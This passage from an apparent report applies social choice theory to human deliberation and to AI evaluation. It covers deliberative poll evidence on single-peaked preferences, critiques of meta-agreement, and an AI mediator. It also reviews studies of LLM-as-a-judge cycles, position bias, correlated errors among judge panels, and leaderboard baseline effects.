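On the high-salience issues, the share rose by 8.1 percentage points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest. In the Australian poll, the best-fitting axis changed during the weekend, and many less-informed participants kept rankings that fitted only the old one.

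List and colleagues judged learning by final knowledge because someone who starts with a high score can't show much improvement. Using the observed gain instead gave essentially the same results. But nobody assigned participants to learn more or less. Those who learned the most may also have been more interested in politics or more willing to think through a ranking, so the comparison doesn't prove that knowledge caused the difference.

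### How much do these figures show about coherence?

All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before and after the discussion, although the winner changed on eight of them. The polls therefore contain no case in which discussion produced a winner where there had been none, so the argument that discussion prevents cycles depends on the general link between single-peakedness and coherence. The levels in the table don't guarantee coherence, since even a 99% fit doesn't rule out a cycle.

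Some of the increase may also reflect people forming a ranking for the first time. In the SWEPCO poll, only 149 of 232 participants had a single favourite policy before the discussion, and 224 did afterwards. By definition, people without a favourite don't have single-peaked preferences. If List and colleagues counted them all as not fitting the axis, then among those with a favourite, the share who fitted it fell from about 63% to 58%. The same calculation for all 13 issues roughly halves the average increase, to about 5 points. Revenue sharing still shows a large rise, from 57% to 82%.

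It's also unclear whether the axes meant anything to the participants. List and colleagues thought the electricity policies could plausibly be ordered from environmental to economic benefits. But the best-fitting axis after the WTU discussion ran from wind and solar power to coal, then conservation, then natural gas. The revenue-sharing axis is much easier to interpret, since it ran from full local control, through voluntary and subsidized sharing, to compulsory sharing. The evidence for meta-agreement is therefore strongest where the options already had an obvious order.

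### An experiment within a poll

A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of a Deliberative Poll changed participants' rankings. They might have changed their minds before the weekend began, while reading the briefing materials or talking to their families. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used the New Haven poll to separate these influences from the organized discussion.

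The 132 participants were randomly assigned to 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport first and the other eight discussed revenue sharing first, then they swapped. Everybody ranked the options at the initial interview, after the first discussion and at the end of the weekend. By the second ranking, the two halves had received the same preparation but had discussed different issues.

| Issue and order of discussion | Initial interview | Midpoint | End |
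|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, discussed first | 47% | 78% | 76% |
| Revenue sharing, discussed second | 56% | 63% | 84% |
| Airport, discussed first | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| Airport, discussed second | 82% | 88% | 84% |

On revenue sharing, each half moved towards a common axis mainly in the period when it discussed the issue. The airport results didn't follow this pattern, and by the midpoint the half that hadn't yet discussed the airport had moved further towards a common axis. Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference to salience. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

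Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than the other polls provide, but the estimate is imprecise. The fairest comparison is at the midpoint, where 78% of one half and 63% of the other fitted an axis on revenue sharing. The standard error of this 15-point gap is about 8 points, based on the standard errors that Farrar and colleagues report. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because they calculated the errors as if each person were independent, although they assigned whole groups to an order and people who talk to one another may change their minds together.

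The design also can't show which part of the sessions mattered. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so participants might have learned the order of the options from a panel rather than from one another. The design can't distinguish meta-agreement from copying either. The final measurements are harder to interpret than the midpoint ones because everyone discussed both issues again on the last morning.

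### Is meta-agreement too much to ask?

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement is much harder to reach than it sounds. Single-peakedness permits many different rankings, so supporters present meta-agreement as a modest alternative to consensus. But the agreement that is supposed to produce those rankings does not allow the same variety.

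Suppose a group agrees that a decision is about productivity. If everyone wants the most productive option and they agree on which options are more productive, they will all give the same ranking, which is substantive agreement. To disagree along an axis, they need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness, and they must accept that an option is more productive exactly when it is less fair. Otherwise, ordering the options by productivity and by fairness produces two different axes.

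The participants must then attach the same meanings to these words and agree on the relevant facts about every option. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political arguments are about these meanings and facts. People who all want fairness may disagree about what it means or which policy would achieve it.

People can support the same ranking for different reasons, so agreeing on a ranking can be easier than agreeing on the reasons for it. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of gender quotas, which liberals and several kinds of feminist have supported in the name of equality while holding very different ideas of an equal society. If discussion had required them to adopt one idea of equality first, they might never have agreed on the policy.

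Their other objection is that meta-agreement suppresses pluralism, because people disagree about how to describe a question as well as how to answer it. Forcing a debate onto one axis turns values that were merely different into opposites, and treats anyone in the middle as compromising between them. It can also make dissenters look irrational. Someone whose ranking doesn't fit the axis may have understood the question differently, but the three-step account treats a failure to fit at the last step as a failure of reasoning.

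This criticism applies more to the proposed explanation than to the poll results. Ottonelli and Porello acknowledge that people's rankings can come to fit a common axis without meta-agreement. Why the rankings fit doesn't matter if a developer needs only a coherent majority, but it does if the developer wants to call the median response a compromise, because that description makes sense only if the raters see the axis as the question at issue.

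### Replies to the critics

In his 2017 review, List considers the objection that many issues don't fit on one dimension. He replies that weaker conditions also prevent cycles. One is value restriction, which doesn't require a common axis. Another, from Feld and Grofman, is a condition under which the majority's ranking is single-peaked on one dimension even though the individual rankings needn't be. He concedes that it is easier to explain how discussion could create a shared axis than how it could produce these weaker conditions.

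Another worry is that discussion pushes people towards extremes. List replies that researchers have observed this mainly in groups of like-minded people, whereas a Deliberative Poll mixes people with different views. Polarized raters can also still have single-peaked preferences, as in the earlier example of 51 raters against 49.

List leaves open whether the effect extends to other issues or to a whole electorate. He also argues that discussion may not have to do much, because even a slight imbalance of a suitable kind between rankings makes cycles very unlikely in a large group. But this also weakens the case for using discussion to prevent cycles, since a large group may well have such an imbalance already.

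### When discussion makes a group less coherent

Discussion can also create cycles. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members change their preferences rationally and may consider options equally good. Discussion tended to bring these groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, which are like single-peaked ones except that several neighbouring options can tie for first place, with preference falling steadily on either side of them.

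Rafiee Rad and Roy study single-plateaued preferences because ties can undermine the usual guarantee, as they did in Fishburn's example with five raters. They argue that single-plateaued preferences allow coherent aggregation when people may express indifference, but that the standard argument from meta-agreement doesn't explain how a group would come to have such preferences.

When the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to make the group's preferences incoherent. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement, so in these simulations, how they responded to one another mattered more than whether they agreed on a dimension. We can't tell from the simulations how strongly biased real raters are.

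Persuading a single rater can create a cycle. In the earlier example of five raters with the majority order c, a, b, a cycle appeared when one of the three who agreed switched to a, b, c. If a discussion caused that switch, the best axis would fit four of the five raters both before and after, so a developer who tracked only that share would see no change.

List reviews a theorem of his own about which kinds of discussion are possible at all. He treats discussion as a process that takes everyone's initial rankings and returns their revised ones, and sets five conditions:

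- It can start from any rankings.
- Everyone still has a ranking afterwards.
- A group that begins in complete agreement stays that way.
- Nobody's initial ranking is always irrelevant to their revised one.
- Each person's revised preference between two options depends only on the group's initial preferences between those two.

With three or more options, the only process that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind. List considers the last condition too strict, because people reasonably learn about a and b from what others think of c. But without it, a participant could misstate their opinion of c to change how others rank a and b. A strategy-proof vote after the discussion wouldn't prevent this, because the other participants' real preferences would already have changed.

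### Discussion with an AI mediator

Language models can now run part of a discussion. An influential early example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. One model drafted group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose one, participants criticized it, and the system revised it.

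The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions also tended to converge after the process.

Convergence is a form of substantive agreement, so it doesn't show that participants came to share an axis. In the Deliberative Polls, substantive agreement and closeness to single-peakedness often moved in opposite directions. A popular group statement isn't evidence of a shared axis either, because it may be like the combined response in the earlier example, which beat three others that formed a cycle.

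The system's choice of a statement doesn't show whether the majority preferences cycled, because the system used the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. This voting rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, but it also produces a result when there is a cycle. To find out whether mediation makes preferences more coherent, researchers would need participants to rank the same statements before and after it. Rankings of the original drafts and of the revised ones wouldn't be comparable, because the options would have changed.

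### Guidelines and calibration sessions

Developers rarely ask raters to deliberate, but they often give them written guidelines. Some also hold calibration sessions, in which raters judge the same examples and discuss where they differed. These practices can have some of the same effects as a Deliberative Poll. Guidelines can specify which quality to judge, and worked examples can show where different responses fall on it.

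Naming the quality may not be enough, since the designers in Zhu and colleagues' study still produced majority cycles when they judged a single criterion such as colour harmony. If this was partly because they had different ideas of harmony, a calibration session could help by asking them to rank several images by harmony before saying which they prefer.

Deliberative Polls differ from rater guidelines and calibration mainly in purpose. The polls' moderators try not to steer participants towards any option or towards consensus, whereas guidelines usually tell raters which end of the scale is better, and calibration often measures how closely their answers match a reference answer. Ottonelli and Porello's argument about productivity applies here. If raters follow a guideline to prefer the more accurate response and agree on the facts, the data will be coherent but will record the developer's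 standard rather than the raters' own preferences.

A developer who wants to learn those preferences could explain the scale without saying which position on it is best. For a set of medical answers, the developer could define caution, order the answers by it, and let raters choose how much caution they want. This would still impose the developer's choice of axis. Raters who care more about length would have to ignore length or depart from the instructions, so a version of the objection about pluralism still applies.

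Discussion has another drawback if the question has a correct answer. List notes that it may make each person more reliable but their judgments less independent. Majority voting benefits from reliable raters, but also from independent ones, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If one persuasive rater convinces the rest of a panel that a false claim is true, their unanimous vote is no better evidence than that rater's opinion.

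Participants in a Deliberative Poll also spend a weekend on one or two issues, while raters may judge hundreds of prompts whose responses differ in unrelated ways. Agreeing to order medical answers from least to most cautious won't help raters compare jokes. Discussion is therefore most practical for a few important prompts, or for a type of prompt that comes up often.

A developer could test whether discussion works by adapting the New Haven design. Raters would rank the responses to two sets of prompts, and randomly chosen panels would then discuss one set or the other before ranking both again. If discussion itself aligns their preferences, the share of raters who fit a common axis should rise more on the prompts they discussed than on the others. The developer should also count the majority cycles, because a cycle can appear even if that share stays the same.

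## Do AI evaluators give coherent judgments?

Language models now make many of the comparisons that human raters used to make. A developer shows a model a prompt and two responses, asks which is better, and uses the answers to train another model or to rank several models. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge.

The theorems about single-peakedness and other restricted domains assume that every rater has a ranking. An AI judge may not have one, because it compares each pair separately and can prefer response a to b, b to c and c to a. One such judge can make a panel's majority preferences cycle, even if the other judges' rankings are single-peaked. If one judge ranks the responses a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, their votes cancel out on every pair, and the majority follows the third judge's cycle.

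### How often does a single judge cycle?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared answers from three models in pairs. It compared each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities of preferring each answer.

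They counted inconsistencies in two ways. The strict count consists almost entirely of cycles. The wider count treats averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, so it also includes cases such as a tying with b and b tying with c while a beats c. The table shows the percentage of instructions with an inconsistency.

| Quality of the three models, best to worst | GPT-4-Turbo, strict | GPT-4-Turbo, wider | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict | GPT-3.5-Turbo, wider |
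|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 0.3% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| Second and third close | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 22.5% |
| First and second close | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| All close | 2.9% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |

True cycles were rare for both judges, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse on the wider count because it mostly chose answers by their position. Averaging the two orders cancelled out this position bias and left many near-ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a bias towards long answers. A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never cycles.

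The order of the answers accounts for much of the inconsistency. When all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo's three verdicts stayed the same in both orders on 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of those instructions produced a cycle. The other 22 cycles came from instructions where at least one verdict changed with the order. Order may not have caused all 22, since verdicts also flip more easily when two answers are about equally good. But showing GPT-4-Turbo both orders, rather than one chosen at random, cut its inconsistencies on the wider count by 17% to 44%.

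Changing the prompt helped less. Giving the judge a checklist of questions to consider reduced the wider count from 68 instructions to 64 but left the number of cycles at 23. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of cycles to 47.

Later studies also find that the rate varies between judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates exclude sets of three in which one answer won both its comparisons, so they are higher than they would be if all sets were counted. Newer models have since replaced these judges, and stronger judges tend to be less sensitive to the order in which answers are presented. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing that order changed 32% of verdicts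 by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12% to 15% of those by the stronger MiniMax models.

### Low averages can hide unreliable cases

A developer can count a judge's cycles from the number of comparisons each response wins. If there are n responses, no ties, and response i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of cycles of three is

$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all sets of three responses. The second counts the sets in which one response beats the other two, which is every set without a cycle. With eight responses there are 56 sets. If the responses win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the second term is also 56, so there are no cycles.

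In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle. But between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. On the worst document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 sets, more than we would expect from coin tosses.

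The cycles had little effect on the overall ranking of the eight systems that wrote the summaries. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. This changed each judge's agreement with the human ranking by at most one of the 28 pairs of systems. The cycles were more useful for identifying which documents a person should check.

A judge can also be consistent within one set of comparisons and give a different ranking in the next. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) gives the example of a judge that picks a ranking at random and then answers every question according to it. Its answers never form a cycle, but its ranking is meaningless. The paper tested three small open models on deciding which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings across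 repeated runs. A developer therefore needs to check both cycles and stability, and neither check can detect a judge that is biased in the same way every time.

### Is a cycle just noise?

Developers often treat an AI judge's cycles as random errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out judgments that form cycles before using the rest for training, and *ELSPR* (2025) removes inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges. Removing them makes sense if the judge has one underlying ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, but *Voting with the Graph* acknowledges that judging by several criteria can produce genuine cycles.

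In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices of seven open models. They repeatedly asked each model to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people to sacrifice in a self-driving car accident. If random errors around fixed scores explained the answers, a model that usually preferred a to b and b to c would prefer a to c at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

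An evaluator can break the rule without its preferences forming a cycle. For example, one that prefers a to b 60% of the time, b to c 60% and a to c 55% breaks the rule, but a still comes first. Some violations were cycles, such as when GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it holds several rankings and draws one at random for each answer. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, two rankings placed Denver third and the most common one placed it 41st, while its actual rank is 19th. The researchers note that correlated errors across comparisons could produce the same pattern, and they have no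 independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the model.

If they are right, one model's judgments can form a cycle for the same reason that the majority judgments of Condorcet's three raters do. Asking the model the same questions more times would then measure the cycle more precisely, not remove it.

### Principles as voters

An AI judge can also give cyclic judgments without any randomness. In Constitutional AI, a training method that uses AI feedback, a model judges responses by a written list of principles. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theory doesn't require voters to be people, so we can treat each principle as a voter that ranks the responses. Arrow's theorem then applies to any rule that combines only these rankings. A judge that picks whichever response wins on more principles is taking a majority vote, which produces the cycle in the earlier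 example of helpfulness, caution and brevity.

Giving the principles different numbers of votes doesn't necessarily remove the cycle. If helpfulness has 40% of the votes and caution and brevity have 30% each, any two still outvote the third, so the cycle remains. It disappears if one principle has more than half the votes, but the ranking then depends on that principle alone.

Weighting the scores instead of the votes does prevent cycles. Let s_k(x) be the score of response x on principle k and w_k the weight of that principle. The judge then prefers the response with the higher total:

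$$S(x) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x)$$

Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking people to justify their rankings by principles from a fixed list, then training a model to rate responses on each principle and combine the ratings into one number. Because each response has one number, the model's judgments form a ranking, possibly with ties. This method avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses how much better one response is than another on each principle, which rankings don't record. Someone has to decide, however, how many points of caution are worth one point of helpfulness.

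The method works only if a response's scores and the weights stay the same whatever the response is compared with. A judge that ignores small differences breaks this condition. Suppose it goes by accuracy when two responses differ by more than one point, and otherwise by brevity:

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 1 |
| y | 6 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 3 |

The accuracy of x and y differs by only one point, so the shorter response, y, wins. Likewise, z beats y. But x and z differ by two points, so x, the more accurate response, beats z. The judge's preferences therefore form a cycle, although its rule sounds sensible and uses only two qualities. A weighted total of accuracy and brevity would rank the responses x, y, z if accuracy counted for more, and z, y, x if brevity did.

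The safest approach is to score each response once, on its own, and derive every comparison from the scores, which removes cycles. The results may still differ from the judge's direct comparisons. For example, a judge may give one response a 4 and another a 3 but prefer the second when it sees them together. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of inconsistency. Scoring does not settle which of the two verdicts is right.

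### Panels of AI judges

Many developers take a majority vote among several models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. That depends on how often the models make the same errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With no correlation this equals n, and with perfect correlation it equals 1.

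*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8.

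When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. On 51 items, all nine disagreed with the human majority, though independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

The panel was about as accurate as its best member on this task (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on two similar ones (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A panel may still be reasonable when a developer has no trusted answers for finding out which model is best.

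More capable judges share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as better:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
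| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, so choosing judges from several providers doesn't ensure independence. The mixed panel had the most independent information but was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the mixed panel was more accurate than the frontier panel, at 71.3% versus 68.0%.

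Hossain and colleagues don't identify why the errors are linked. Some might be mistakes in the benchmark, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. But other studies have also found linked errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one benchmark and 42% on another, and that more accurate models agreed more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

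Adding copies of the same model improves accuracy even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using five copies of Qwen3-1.7B instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Correlated votes can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and had ten judges vote on each. Treating all 1,000 votes as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair was counted only once.

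### Agreement produces coherence, whatever the judges agree on

If more than half the judges on a panel share a ranking, the majority's preferences can't cycle, even if the ranking is inaccurate and nobody else shares it. In the earlier example of five answers ordered from briefest (A) to longest (E), the human raters' Condorcet winner was C. A panel of AI judges that all favoured longer answers would rank them E, D, C, B, A. That profile is single-peaked and every vote is unanimous, but four of the five human raters prefer C to the panel's choice, E.

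A low cycle rate may therefore result from shared errors. Independent mistakes sometimes produce cycles by chance, especially on small panels, but identical mistakes never do if each judge is transitive. Shared errors also make a panel more likely to pass a test for single-peakedness.

To represent people, a panel would have to reproduce their disagreements as well as their most common view. Chawla and colleagues compared models' answers to the self-driving car dilemmas with human answers, which they described best with three rankings. The largest, covering 59% of comparisons, protected children and pregnant women. Another, covering 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B's answers fitted a single ranking similar to the first. A panel of copies of that model would be coherent and would roughly match the most common human view, but it would leave out the second.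 An older model, Gemma 3 12B, had two main rankings, but neither matched either of these human rankings, so having several rankings doesn't make a model representative.

Some researchers instead prompt models to answer as people from different groups. Chawla and colleagues cite evidence that these simulated respondents can flatten or misrepresent those groups. Flattening would make a simulated population look more coherent than the real one, and misrepresentation could create or remove a cycle. A developer could check a simulated panel by having it and a sample of real people rank the same responses, then comparing the best-fitting axes and the number of cycles.

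### Leaderboards

Many leaderboards also use AI judges to rank models by their results in pairwise contests. To save money, some compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank the models by how often they beat it. This always produces a ranking, even if the judge's preferences contain cycles, but a different baseline may produce a different ranking.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models, using each in turn as the baseline for a ranking. Only four models held the same position in every ranking. When the judge compared GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o directly, they came out even. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

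The instability didn't require a cycle among the models. Xu and colleagues found no cycles when the judge saw every pair in both orders, twice each. When they used only one randomly chosen verdict per comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Most of the instability therefore came from winning margins that didn't fit a single scale, and probably from chance differences between closely matched models.

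A baseline can also be uninformative. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They compared each baseline's ranking with one based on comparing every pair of models directly. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, as the baseline, the two rankings disagreed on 5 of the 231 pairs. With o3, the strongest model, they disagreed on 21. o3 beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts revealed little about how the others ranked. This would happen even if the judge's preferences were always transitive.

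Comparing every pair avoids the need to choose a baseline. Xu and colleagues did this and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a correction for answer length. Their ranking differed from the human votes on Chatbot Arena for 13 of 190 pairs, compared with 17 for the standard AlpacaEval ranking.

The result still depends on which models take part, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks models by average win rate, as the Borda count does. Suppose model X beats Y on 55% of prompts and Z on 52%, while Y beats Z on 70%. X beats both, but Y ranks first because its average win rate is 57.5%, against 53.5% for X. If Z leaves the leaderboard, X ranks first. If Z's developer instead enters a second, nearly identical version, Y's lead over X in average win rate roughly doubles.

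Near-duplicates can distort other voting rules too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. Two similar models from one company would split first places in the same way on a leaderboard that counted only first places.
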